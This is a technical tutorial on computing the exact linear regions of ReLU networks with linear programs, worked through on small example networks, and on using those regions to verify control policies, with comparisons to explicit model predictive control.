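# Exact linear regions of neural networks: computing them with linear programs and using them to check policies

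## What does it mean for a network to be linear on a region?

In a ReLU network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero if it is not. The network computes a piecewise affine function, which means that the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the output is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). These pieces are usually called "linear regions", with "linear" used loosely to mean affine. For a small enough network, a computer can find every piece exactly. A question about the network, such as how large its output can get, then becomes a finite list of questions about affine functions on flat-sided sets, which mathematicians have known how to answer for decades.

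### From weighted sums to affine pieces

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which takes only the previous layer's output as its input. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) write the output of one neuron as σ(w · h + b) in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. Here h is the list of outputs from the previous layer, the weights w and the bias b are numbers learned in training, and σ is the activation function, a fixed function of one number.

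Without the activation function, a single layer could replace any number of layers. Two layers, for example, would compute W2(W1x + b1) + b2, which multiplies out to the single affine function (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z). Its graph is straight except for one bend at zero.

That one bend produces all the pieces. At any given input, each neuron is either on, and passes its weighted sum along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Both operations are affine, so as long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is a chain of affine maps and collapses into one affine function, just as it would with no activation function. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ on/off combinations, so it has finitely many affine formulas. *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*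 (Karg and Lucia, 2018) proves in one sentence that the network is piecewise affine, because it composes affine maps with a function that is itself piecewise affine. The network is also continuous, because weighted sums and max(0, z) are. The formulas of two neighboring pieces therefore agree where the pieces meet, although the slope can jump there.

A network with three neurons is enough to see this:

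f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)), for x1 and x2 between −2 and 2.

At the input (0.5, −1) the inner neurons output 0.5 and 0, and the network outputs 0.5. Raise x1 a little and the output falls by the same amount; change x2 a little and nothing happens. Around this input, then, the network is the function 1 − x1. Going through the other cases gives five formulas in all:

- f = 1 where x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0
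- f = 1 − x1 where 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 0
- f = 1 − x2 where x1 ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- f = 1 − x1 − x2 where x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1
- f = 0 on the rest of the square

The last of these regions is not convex. It contains the inputs (2, −2) and (−2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 0), where the output is 1. Algorithms therefore mostly work with cells, the sets of inputs that share one on/off list. A cell is always convex, and a linear region may consist of several cells.

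### Polytopes and linear programs

A set with no dents is called convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The simplest flat-sided example is a half-space, the set of all x with a · x ≤ b for some fixed nonzero vector a and number b. In the plane, a half-space is a line together with everything on one side of it.

An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, and Olinick (2023), in *Linear Programming Part II*, gives a proof that fits in two lines:

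1. Any point w on the segment from y to z is a weighted average of y and z, so a · w is the same weighted average of the numbers a · y and a · z; if neither number exceeds b, their average cannot exceed it, and a half-space that contains y and z therefore contains w.
2. If y and z lie in every one of several half-spaces, then by line 1 each of these contains the segment, and so does their intersection.

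A polytope is a bounded intersection of finitely many half-spaces. For example, the triangle on which the example network equals 1 − x1 − x2 is a polytope defined by three inequalities.

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function c · x over all x that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. If these inequalities describe a non-empty polytope, at least one of its corners is optimal. Olinick's argument for the plane starts with a line through any interior point. The function is affine along the line, so at one of the two points where the line leaves the polygon, its value is at least as high as at the interior point. That exit point lies on an edge, and the same reasoning along the edge leads to a corner. Several points can tie for the optimum. For example, on the triangle, 1 − x1 − x2 has its minimum of 0 along the whole slanted side, including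 both corners, but its maximum of 1 only at the corner (0, 0).

Linear programs can be solved without trying every corner of the feasible set, which matters because a cube in 20 dimensions has only 40 inequalities but 1,048,576 corners. Nemirovski (2024), in *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, credits Khachiyan with showing in 1979 that linear programs with rational data can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Khachiyan used the ellipsoid method, but people now run other algorithms. According to Nemirovski, commercial solvers now default to interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible set.

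So the largest output of a ReLU network on one cell is easy to find with a linear program, because the cell is a polytope (once the inputs have bounds) and the output there is affine. Over the whole input box the output is not affine, so a single linear program of this kind is not enough to find the maximum.

### Why someone would want to know about every input

A policy is the function a controller or agent uses to turn an observation into an action. For a drone, the observation might be a dozen numbers for position, speed and tilt, and the action might be four motor commands. A ReLU network can serve as the policy, with the observation as its input and the action as its output.

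The usual way to test a policy is to run it on a large sample of inputs. If the policy's action is dangerous on one ten-millionth of the volume of the input box, a million test inputs drawn uniformly at random have about a 90 per cent chance of all missing that part. But a controller that acts a hundred times a second makes 8.64 million decisions a day. Its inputs are not random draws, because each action moves the system to its next state, so the policy can repeatedly lead the system back to the dangerous part.

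Sampling may be the only practical way to check a large system, and Karg and Lucia use statistical verification to assess their network controllers. But a statistical result holds only relative to the chosen distribution of test cases. The person responsible for a controller usually wants a guarantee, for instance that no state within the operating range makes the valve open beyond its limit. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) uses optimisation to determine whether a network trained to imitate an existing controller has been trained well enough to guarantee that the system stays stable under its control. This is done before deployment, with exact computation instead of test runs. Such proofs are conceivable because the network's infinitely many inputs fall into finitely many regions, and the network is affine on each.

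### The precedent: explicit model predictive control

Control engineers have worked with maps of this kind for about 25 years. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the system to predict some number of steps ahead and solves an optimisation problem for the best sequence of actions that respects all limits. It applies only the first action, then starts over from the next measurement. Karg and Lucia recall that having to solve an optimisation problem at every time step traditionally limited MPC to slow systems such as chemical processes.

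When model predictive control (MPC) uses a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear inequality limits, an engineer can solve the optimisation problem for all states in advance and store the answer. This is called "explicit" MPC. The current state x enters the problem only as a parameter, and *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) showed that the resulting action is a continuous, piecewise affine function of x. The journal version is *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad and colleagues, 2002). The action is piecewise affine for a reason similar to the one for ReLU networks. While the same limits bind at the optimum, the optimal action is an affine function of the state, and when a different set of limits binds, a different affine function applies.

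A system with a single state shows the idea. Let the next state be x + u, let the action u lie between −1 and 1, and let the controller minimise (x + u)² + u². With no limits the best action would be −x/2. With them, the stored answer has three rows: u = 1 for x ≤ −2, u = −x/2 for x between −2 and 2, and u = −1 for x ≥ 2. Every row pairs some inequalities with an affine law. The same controller is also a small ReLU network,

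u = 1 − ReLU(x/2 + 1) + ReLU(x/2 − 1),

as one can check row by row.

Karg and Lucia proved that ReLU networks can represent any explicit MPC law exactly, after a rescaling of inputs and outputs. They write each component of the action as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions. Each convex function is the maximum of its affine pieces, which a deep ReLU network can compute with one more neuron per hidden layer than there are state variables, so two such networks are enough for each component. Their depth may have to be as large as the number of pieces, so the theorem is more useful as a proof that a network exists than as a guide to building one.

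Bemporad (2015), in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*, describes the stored controller as "a lookup table of affine gains". According to MathWorks' *Explicit MPC*, the documentation of a current commercial tool, the controller estimates the state at each time step, finds the region that contains it, looks up that region's constants F and G, and evaluates u = Fx + G. A person can also read the table. The entries of F are the gains, which give how strongly each action responds to each measurement, and the inequalities define the region where those gains apply.

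A well-known weakness of the tables is their size. Karg and Lucia report that the number of regions grows exponentially with the prediction horizon and the number of constraints, and MathWorks warns that memory can rule the approach out for medium to large problems. Computing the tables is also difficult. With m constraints there are 2ᵐ candidate sets of binding limits, most of which may not correspond to any state, so implementations find the non-empty regions one by one, as *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025) explains. The solver used there searches systematically from each region to its neighbours. A network with n neurons has the same difficulty, with 2ⁿ on/off lists instead of 2ᵐ sets of binding limits.

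The analogy is limited because the two tables have different origins. An explicit MPC table is the solution of an optimisation problem that an engineer wrote down, and it inherits the stability and performance properties of that design, as Bemporad stressed in 2000. A trained network is a set of weights with no table and no such inherited properties, so someone has to compute the rows and then check whether the controller they describe works well.

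### Which layers qualify

All of this depends on the network's components. Compositions, sums and maxima of piecewise affine functions are also piecewise affine, which covers many common layers. Huchette and colleagues treat convolutional networks as a special case of fully connected networks, with many weights absent and the others shared. They also note that extra neurons can emulate the skip connections of residual networks.

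| Layer or function | What it computes | Piecewise affine? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Wx + b | Yes |
| Convolution | One weighted sum, repeated across positions | Yes |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z is positive, otherwise a small multiple of z | Yes |
| Max-pooling | The largest of several values; max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) | Yes |
| Residual connection | A layer's output plus its input | Yes, if the layer is |
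| tanh | A smooth S-shaped curve | No |
| GELU | z times the normal distribution function at z | No |
| Softmax attention | An average whose weights depend on the input through exponentials | No |
| Layer normalisation | Values minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation | No |

Tanh and GELU are not piecewise affine because they curve. Layer normalisation is not piecewise affine because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input. (Batch normalisation is affine after training, when it uses a stored mean and standard deviation.) Attention is not piecewise affine because its scores are products of two vectors that both vary with the input, which makes them quadratic, and softmax then applies an exponential to them. A standard transformer, the architecture behind large language models, is therefore not piecewise affine as a whole, whichever activation function its other layers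 use.

A smooth function at the very end of a network is easier to handle than one in a hidden layer. Softmax keeps the order of its inputs, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring action picks the same one without it. Policies for continuous control often end with a tanh that keeps each action within a fixed range. Since tanh always increases, a limit on the action translates into a limit on the weighted sum beneath it. For example, the action is at most 0.5 exactly when that sum is at most about 0.549. In both cases one can remove the last function and analyse the ReLU network underneath, but this does not work for a tanh in a hidden layer.

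## How is the cell around a given input found?

One run of the network is enough to find the cell around an input. The run shows which neurons are on and which are off, and this activation pattern determines the cell. A few matrix products then turn the pattern into explicit inequalities that define the cell. The procedure needs no search or optimisation, so it also works for networks with far too many cells to list.

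### From a forward pass to a list of inequalities

Liu, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology*, give the procedure in matrix form. Suppose the network has k hidden layers, where layer j has the weight matrix Wⱼ and the bias vector bⱼ. After them comes an output layer with weights V and biases c and no ReLU. For an input x₀, the steps are:

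1. Run the network on x₀. For every neuron, record 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 if it is not.
2. For each layer j, write that layer's ones and zeros on the diagonal of a square matrix Dⱼ whose other entries are all zero. Multiplying by Dⱼ keeps the sums of the neurons that are on and replaces the others by zero, which is what ReLU does at x₀.
3. Multiply the layers out. Start with Ŵ₁ = W₁ and b̂₁ = b₁, and continue with Ŵⱼ = WⱼDⱼ₋₁Ŵⱼ₋₁ and b̂ⱼ = WⱼDⱼ₋₁b̂ⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ. These are the effective weights and biases of layer j. For every input with the same pattern as x₀, the weighted sums of layer j are Ŵⱼx + b̂ⱼ, written directly in terms of the network's input.
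4. Write one inequality per neuron. If ŵ is the neuron's row of Ŵⱼ and b̂ its entry of b̂ⱼ, a neuron that is on gives −ŵ · x ≤ b̂, and a neuron that is off gives ŵ · x ≤ −b̂.
5. Stack these rows, together with two rows per input for the domain box, into one system Ax ≤ b (where b now stands for all the right-hand sides). On the cell, the network's output is VDₖ(Ŵₖx + b̂ₖ) + c.

A policy with 12 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons gives 128 inequalities in 12 unknowns, plus 24 for the box. Programmers can also get the rows without writing out the matrix products. A neuron's effective weights ŵ are the gradient of its weighted sum with respect to the input at x₀, which any deep learning library can compute. Its effective bias is the weighted sum at x₀ minus ŵ · x₀.

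In the example f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)), neurons 1 and 2 form the first layer and have the sums x1 and x2. Neuron 3 is the outer ReLU. It has weights (−1, −1) and bias 1, and the output layer passes its value on unchanged. At the input (0.5, −1) the three sums are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the pattern is 101. D₁ has the diagonal (1, 0), which deletes the second weight of neuron 3. Its effective weights are (−1, 0) and its effective bias is still 1. The three inequalities are:

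- neuron 1, on: −x1 ≤ 0
- neuron 2, off: x2 ≤ 0
- neuron 3, on: x1 ≤ 1

Inside the square [−2, 2]², the inequalities leave the rectangle with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 0. The output there is 1 − x1, the same formula that small changes to the input gave in the first section. Three of the four rows for the square are redundant, and a linear program can detect such rows.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, explain why the inequalities describe the cell exactly. The first layer's sums are affine functions of the input everywhere, so its inequalities hold for exactly the inputs that put this layer in the recorded state. For those inputs, the second layer's sums equal Ŵ₂x + b̂₂, so its inequalities are also correct, and the same argument applies to each remaining layer. A later layer's inequalities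 are therefore meaningful only together with those of the layers before it. For example, the input (0.5, 1.2) satisfies x1 ≤ 1, but neuron 3 is off there because neuron 2 has turned on and changed neuron 3's sum.

Inputs at which a neuron's sum is exactly zero lie on the border between cells. Stargalla and colleagues count such a neuron as off, so their cells contain some of their sides and not others. For computation it is easier to use ≤ everywhere and let neighbouring cells share their common side. Both cells' affine functions give the same output there, because ReLU(0) is 0 whether the neuron is treated as on or off.

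The method also works with leaky ReLU, where the small slope replaces the zeros on the diagonal of Dⱼ. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that cells are convex for every piecewise linear activation function.

### The seven cells of the example

Three neurons allow eight patterns, and seven of them occur.

| Pattern (neurons 1, 2, 3) | Where in the square | Output | Area |
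|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 101 | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | 1 − x1 | 2 |
| 011 | x1 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | 1 − x2 | 2 |
| 100 | x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 010 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 111 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| 110 | x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The missing pattern is 000. With neurons 1 and 2 off, the effective weights of neuron 3 are (0, 0) and its sum is 1 everywhere, so it cannot be off. Its inequality would be 0 ≤ −1. A pattern chosen at random may give an empty set like this one, but a pattern recorded from a real input never does, because that input satisfies every row.

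The areas add up to 16, the area of the square. The first layer cuts the square into four quadrants of area 4. Neuron 3 leaves the lower left quadrant whole, cuts the upper left and lower right quadrants into two pieces of area 2 each, and cuts the upper right quadrant into pieces of area 0.5 and 3.5.

### Cells and linear regions

The table has seven rows but only five different outputs. Neuron 3 is off in cells 100, 110 and 010, so the output is 0 in all three. Cell 110 shares a side with each of the other two, so the three form one linear region with an area of 7.5, almost half the square. This is the non-convex region from the first section.

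Two networks that compute the same function have the same linear regions, but they can have different cells because a cell depends on what every neuron does. Hanin and Rolnick prove that every linear region is a union of cells, up to boundary points, so a network has at least as many cells as linear regions. They describe two ways in which cells can merge. A whole layer can be off, as in the example, where the second layer consists of neuron 3 alone, or the affine functions on two neighbouring cells can coincide, which requires special weights. They also show that for typical weights most cells lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are close. In the example, an unusually large share of the cells merge because the last hidden layer has only one neuron.

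Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, and "linear region" itself has several meanings. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use, some based on patterns and others on the function, and the number of regions a network has can depend on the definition. In the example, three of the definitions give seven regions and the other three give five. Under one of the definitions that give seven, the number of regions is the smallest number of convex pieces, fitted together side to side, such that the function is affine on each piece. The region where f = 0 needs three such pieces, because it contains the points (1, −2), (0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 1), and the segment between any two of them leaves the region.

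It also matters whether regions are open or closed sets. The formula 1 − x1 is correct on the rectangle 101 and along the line x1 = 1 above it, where both the formula and the network give 0. The largest closed connected set on which f equals 1 − x1 is therefore the rectangle plus a line that runs up into the middle of the zero region, and requiring regions to be open excludes such lines.

With open regions, two cells belong to the same region if they have the same affine function and a chain of shared facets connects them through cells with that function. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x − y) is zero on the upper left and lower right quadrants, but these are two linear regions because they meet only at the origin. According to Stargalla and colleagues, an earlier counting algorithm merged cells that merely touched, so it did not produce the regions its author had defined. Merging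 only across shared facets would fix it.

### Why later boundaries bend

The boundary of a neuron is the set of inputs where its weighted sum is zero. For a neuron in the first layer, this is a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The boundary of neuron 3 in the example is ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) = 1. It enters the square from below along the vertical line x1 = 1, turns at (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1), turns again, and leaves to the left along x2 = 1. Mathematicians call such a set a bent hyperplane.

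The boundary of neuron 3 turns where its effective weights change. Below the line x2 = 0, neuron 2 is off and the effective weights of neuron 3 are (−1, 0), so its boundary is vertical. Above that line, neuron 2 is on and passes x2 to neuron 3 with weight −1, so the effective weights become (−1, −1) and the boundary is diagonal.

In general, when a neuron switches on, the sum of a neuron in the next layer gains a term equal to the connecting weight times the first neuron's own sum. The first neuron's sum is zero at the point of switching, so the new term starts from zero and the second neuron's boundary changes direction there without a gap.

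Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, a neuron's boundary lies on a single hyperplane within each cell formed by the earlier layers. The boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The boundaries of two neurons in the same layer can cross without bending each other, because neither neuron receives the other's output.

Although each piece of a bent hyperplane is flat, the whole can have a complicated shape. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The three first-layer lines make seven cells. The fourth neuron's boundary is a closed ring of six segments around the middle cell, and it cuts each of the other six cells in two, for a total of 13. A bent hyperplane can also consist of several disconnected pieces. So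 the region where a later-layer neuron is on may have holes or separate parts, even though every cell is convex.

### How the cells fit together

The cells cover the input space and overlap only at their borders. Any two cells share a whole side, a whole corner or nothing. A collection of polyhedra with this property, in which the sides and corners also count as members, is called a polyhedral complex. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) define the complex of a ReLU network layer by layer in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*. The first layer's hyperplanes cut the input space into polyhedra. On each of these, the second layer's sums are affine, so each second-layer neuron makes at most one flat cut. Later layers cut the resulting pieces further. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the same construction.

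Each piece of the complex has a sign vector with one entry per neuron, which is + if the neuron's sum is positive on the piece, − if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero throughout. The cell 101 has the sign vector (+, −, +). Its right side, where x1 = 1, has (+, −, 0), and the upper end of that side, the corner (1, 0), has (+, 0, 0). If the lines of the example continue past the edges of the square, the complex has seven cells, nine sides and three corners, so it uses 19 of the 27 possible sign vectors.

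Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, proves that no two pieces have the same sign vector. For almost all weights, the number of zeros in a piece's sign vector equals the number of inputs minus the piece's dimension, so a cell has no zeros, a facet has one, and a corner has as many as the network has inputs. One piece is a side or corner of another if all its nonzero signs match the other's.

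The zeros carry information that on/off patterns lack. Masden gives two networks, each with two inputs and four hidden neurons, that produce the same 17 combinations of on/off states and output sign. The set where the output is zero is bounded in one network and unbounded in the other, so a list of patterns does not determine how the cells are arranged.

The sign vectors of the corners determine all the cells, provided the weights are not special and the complex has corners. In the example, the sign vectors are (0, 0, +) at the origin, (+, 0, 0) at (1, 0) and (0, +, 0) at (0, 1). Replacing each zero with + or − gives the sign vectors of the four cells around each corner. Together, the three corners give all seven cells, and the impossible pattern (−, −, −) never appears.

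This approach also avoids a problem with rounding, which often makes a neuron's computed value at a corner a tiny nonzero number when the exact value is zero. Masden's algorithm finds each corner by solving the equations of the boundaries that meet there. Those boundaries determine which signs are zero, and small rounding errors do not affect the other signs.

### Crossing a facet

For almost all weights, exactly one neuron switches when an input crosses a facet from one cell to another. This is because each neuron's sum changes continuously, so a neuron can switch only where its sum is zero, and only one sum is zero on a facet away from its edges. From the cell 101 in the example, crossing x1 = 0 leads to 001, crossing x2 = 0 leads to 111, and crossing x1 = 1 leads to 100.

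Flipping an entry of a pattern gives a neighbouring cell only if the corresponding inequality forms a facet of the current cell. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) build the inequalities around an observation to explain a learned control policy's decision. They write that one can find adjacent polytopes by flipping any of the bits. But flipping the third entry of 001 gives 000, which is empty. Flipping the first entry of 100 also gives 000, since the cell 100 lies to the right of x1 = 1 and never reaches the line x1 = 0.

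Even two cells that both exist and differ in one neuron need not be neighbours. Liu and colleagues state that two polyhedra share a facet if and only if their patterns differ in exactly one bit, but a network with a single input shows that the "if" part can fail:

g(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) + 1).

For x ≥ −2 the outer sum equals |x| − 1. With the neurons in the order x, x + 2 and outer sum, the pattern is 011 for x between −2 and −1, and 111 for x above 1. These patterns differ in one entry, but the interval from −1 to 1 separates the two cells, and getting from one to the other takes three crossings, through the patterns 010 and 110. The number of differing entries is therefore only a lower bound on the number of facets to cross. This does not affect Liu and colleagues' search for neighbours, because that search flips only the entries whose inequalities form facets.

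### When the weights are special

The one-neuron rule assumes what mathematicians call general position, which Grigsby and Lindsey split into two conditions. A network is generic if the hyperplanes within each layer meet as randomly placed ones would. In the plane, this means no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point. A network is transversal if no neuron's sum is zero throughout a cell, side or corner made by the earlier layers. They prove that almost all networks satisfy both conditions, meaning the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights and biases. Masden's results need a somewhat stronger version of the second condition, which also holds for almost all weights.

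The assumption fails if the bias of neuron 3 in the example is 0 instead of 1. The neuron's sum is then −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), which is zero on the entire lower left quadrant. This makes its "boundary" a two-dimensional area, as Grigsby and Lindsey point out for this kind of network. Any nonzero bias removes the problem.

Exceptions of zero volume can still occur in practice, because people do not always choose weights at random. A common way to carry a value y through a ReLU layer unchanged is to use two neurons with the sums y and −y, since ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y. Both neurons have the boundary y = 0, so at least two neurons switch at every crossing. Networks without biases are another case, because all their first-layer boundaries pass through the origin. Fu (2025), in *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*, has an example with both features:

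max(0, x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x − y)).

The function has three linear regions, and the network has five cells, which all meet at the origin. Crossing the horizontal axis to the right of the origin switches two neurons, and crossing it to the left switches three.

If too many boundaries meet at one corner, the rule that counts zeros fails there, but crossing a facet elsewhere can still switch a single neuron. If boundaries coincide along a facet, the one-neuron rule fails. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with six hidden neurons in which moving from the upper left quadrant to the lower left one switches five neurons at once, changing the pattern from 010110 to 001001. A program that flips only the second neuron gets the pattern 000110, whose inequalities include both y ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0. These leave only a line, so the program misses the cell on the other side. It is safer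 to run the network at a point just beyond the facet and record the pattern there.

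## What can linear programs tell us about one cell?

The inequalities Ax ≤ b define a cell, but a reader can't tell how wide the cell is or how large the output gets inside it by looking at 150 of them. Linear programs (LPs) compute most such properties exactly. All the LPs in this section use the cell's rows aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ as constraints, sometimes with slight changes.

The worked case is the triangle 111 of the example network, where all three neurons are on:

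- neuron 1: −x1 ≤ 0
- neuron 2: −x2 ≤ 0
- neuron 3: x1 + x2 ≤ 1

The square [−2, 2]² adds four more rows, but its sides do not touch the triangle.

### Is there anything inside?

A pattern obtained by flipping an entry may have no cell, and one can check this by giving a solver the constraints and nothing to optimise:

minimise 0 subject to Ax ≤ b.

The solver returns a point that satisfies every row or reports that none exists. For the pattern 000, it immediately reports that none exists, because the rows include 0 ≤ −1. In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith use this LP when they turn a policy network into a decision tree, to leave out branches that no input can reach.

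A non-empty set may still be flat, like a line segment in the plane. A second LP detects this:

maximise t subject to aᵢ · x + t ≤ bᵢ for every row, and t ≤ 1.

The variable t is the margin by which x satisfies all the rows at once. If the largest possible t is positive, the set has an interior. If it is zero, the set is non-empty but has no interior, and if it is negative, the set is empty. The LP is always feasible, because a sufficiently negative t satisfies every row, so we don't need a separate LP to test for emptiness. We cap t at 1 because it could otherwise increase without limit in some unbounded cells.

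On the triangle, the first two rows require x1 ≥ t and x2 ≥ t, and the third requires x1 + x2 + t ≤ 1. Together they give 3t ≤ 1, so the largest possible t is 1/3, reached at (1/3, 1/3).

The interior test goes wrong if a row is all zeros. If neuron 3 had bias 0, the special case from the previous section, its row in the lower left quadrant would be 0 ≤ 0. The test would turn this into t ≤ 0 and report a flat set, although the quadrant has an area of 4. Vincent and Schwager (2020) call such rows "not uncommon" in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, which presents an algorithm for listing a network's cells. A program should delete these rows before it runs the test.

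### The largest ball

The value t = 1/3 is not a distance. To get one, look for the largest ball that fits inside the cell, known as the Chebyshev ball:

maximise r subject to aᵢ · x + ‖aᵢ‖ r ≤ bᵢ for every row, and r ≥ 0.

Here x is the centre, r is the radius, and ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of the vector aᵢ. The point of the ball closest to violating row i lies a distance r from the centre in the direction of aᵢ. At that point the left side of the row equals aᵢ · x + ‖aᵢ‖ r, so the whole ball satisfies the row exactly when this number is at most bᵢ. These constraints are linear in x and r because the lengths ‖aᵢ‖ are fixed numbers.

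For the triangle, the lengths are 1, 1 and √2, so the constraints become x1 ≥ r, x2 ≥ r and x1 + x2 + √2 r ≤ 1. The largest r that satisfies them is 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.293, with the centre at (0.293, 0.293).

The two results differ because the interior test subtracts the same t from every right-hand side, and a slack of t on the slanted side is a distance of only t/√2. The point (1/3, 1/3) is 0.333 away from the horizontal and vertical sides but 0.236 from the slanted one. The ball's centre is equally far from all three sides.

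So t also depends on how one writes the inequalities. If we multiply neuron 3's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function on the same cells. But the third row becomes 10x1 + 10x2 ≤ 10, and t rises from 1/3 to 10/21, or about 0.476, while the radius stays at 0.293. The longer version of *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) first divides every row by its length, which makes the two LPs the same apart from the cap on t.

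The radius reflects how narrow a cell is, so a very long cell can still have a tiny radius. The centre need not be unique. In the rectangle 101, which is 1 wide and 2 high, the ball of radius 0.5 can slide up and down. The radius also depends on the units of the inputs. If one input is a position in metres and another is an angle in radians, the radius mixes the two units, so it is best to rescale the inputs first.

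### Which inequalities are facets

Most rows of a typical cell are redundant, meaning that the set stays the same without them. The test for row i is

maximise aᵢ · x subject to all the other rows.

If the maximum is at most bᵢ, the other rows imply row i. If the maximum is larger, or doesn't exist because the set defined by the other rows is unbounded in that direction, then row i cuts off part of that set and defines a facet. Programmers often keep row i in the LP with the right-hand side bᵢ + 1, which guarantees that a maximum exists and doesn't change the result of the test.

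The triangle's third row is x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Subject to the other six rows, the maximum of x1 + x2 is 4, which is more than 1, so the row is a facet. For the square's row x1 ≤ 2, the maximum of x1 over the triangle is 1, so that row is redundant. Of the seven rows, only the three neuron rows remain.

Algorithms that move from cell to cell require each cell's facets, as do explanations of a policy's decision. Explicit model predictive control also relies on removing redundant constraints to find facets. Jones and Maciejowski describe this removal as a base operation of several algorithms that compute such controllers in *Primal-Dual Enumeration for Multiparametric Linear Programming*.

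Duplicate rows can cause a facet to be missed. For example, the two neurons with sums y and −y that carry a value through a layer both contribute the row −y ≤ 0 where the first is on and the second is off. Each copy is redundant given the other, so a program that tests every row against the full list removes both and loses the facet. Vincent and Schwager therefore remove duplicates first. Recording which neurons shared the row is still useful, since several of them may switch at that facet.

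Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a different test. They reverse one inequality, keep the rest, and count the row as a boundary if the resulting set is non-empty. This usually gives the same answer, but not when a redundant row touches the cell. For example, adding the row x1 ≤ 1 to the triangle cuts nothing off, but reversing it to x1 ≥ 1 leaves the single point (1, 0), so the test wrongly counts the row as a boundary. For almost all weights, no neuron's row touches a cell this way, but it can happen in networks with special weights. Applying the interior test to the reversed set, instead of checking only that it is non-empty, solves the problem.

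### Bounding box and output range

The smallest axis-parallel box around a cell takes two LPs per input: minimise xⱼ and maximise xⱼ, both subject to Ax ≤ b. The triangle's bounding box is the unit square, twice its area. (Boxes inside a cell are harder to find, and so is the cell's volume.)

Two LPs also give the exact smallest and largest values of the cell's affine output function, which are 0 and 1 on the triangle. Computing these values over the bounding box instead would give the wrong minimum, because the triangle's formula 1 − x1 − x2 equals −1 at the box's corner (1, 1), and the network never outputs −1. That corner is outside the triangle, where a different formula applies.

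An LP can bound each of a network's outputs over the cell, as well as any weighted sum of them. If a policy picks the action with the highest score, an LP can test whether action i beats action k anywhere in the cell by maximising i's score minus k's, which is also affine there. If the maximum is negative, action i scores lower than action k throughout the cell.

Xu and colleagues look for the input in a cell where a softmax classifier gives the correct class its lowest probability. With two classes this is an LP, because the probability always falls as the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's. With more classes it is no longer an LP, because it means maximising a sum of exponentials of affine functions. Xu and colleagues claim that the optimum is guaranteed because this sum is convex, but convexity guarantees this only for minimising. For example, eˣ + e⁻²ˣ on the interval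 from −1 to 1 has a local maximum at each end, and a solver that only moves uphill can stop at the lower one. The maximum lies at a corner of the cell, but a cell may have far too many corners to try. Finding the two points of a cell that are farthest apart also means maximising a convex function, so it is hard for the same reason.

### Does the cell meet a given set?

If the set is also a polytope, with inequalities Gx ≤ h, we can test whether it intersects the cell by stacking its rows under the cell's and running the emptiness test. If the set is a union of several polytopes, we run the test once for each. A single point doesn't need an LP, because we can substitute it into Ax ≤ b and check whether the inequalities hold.

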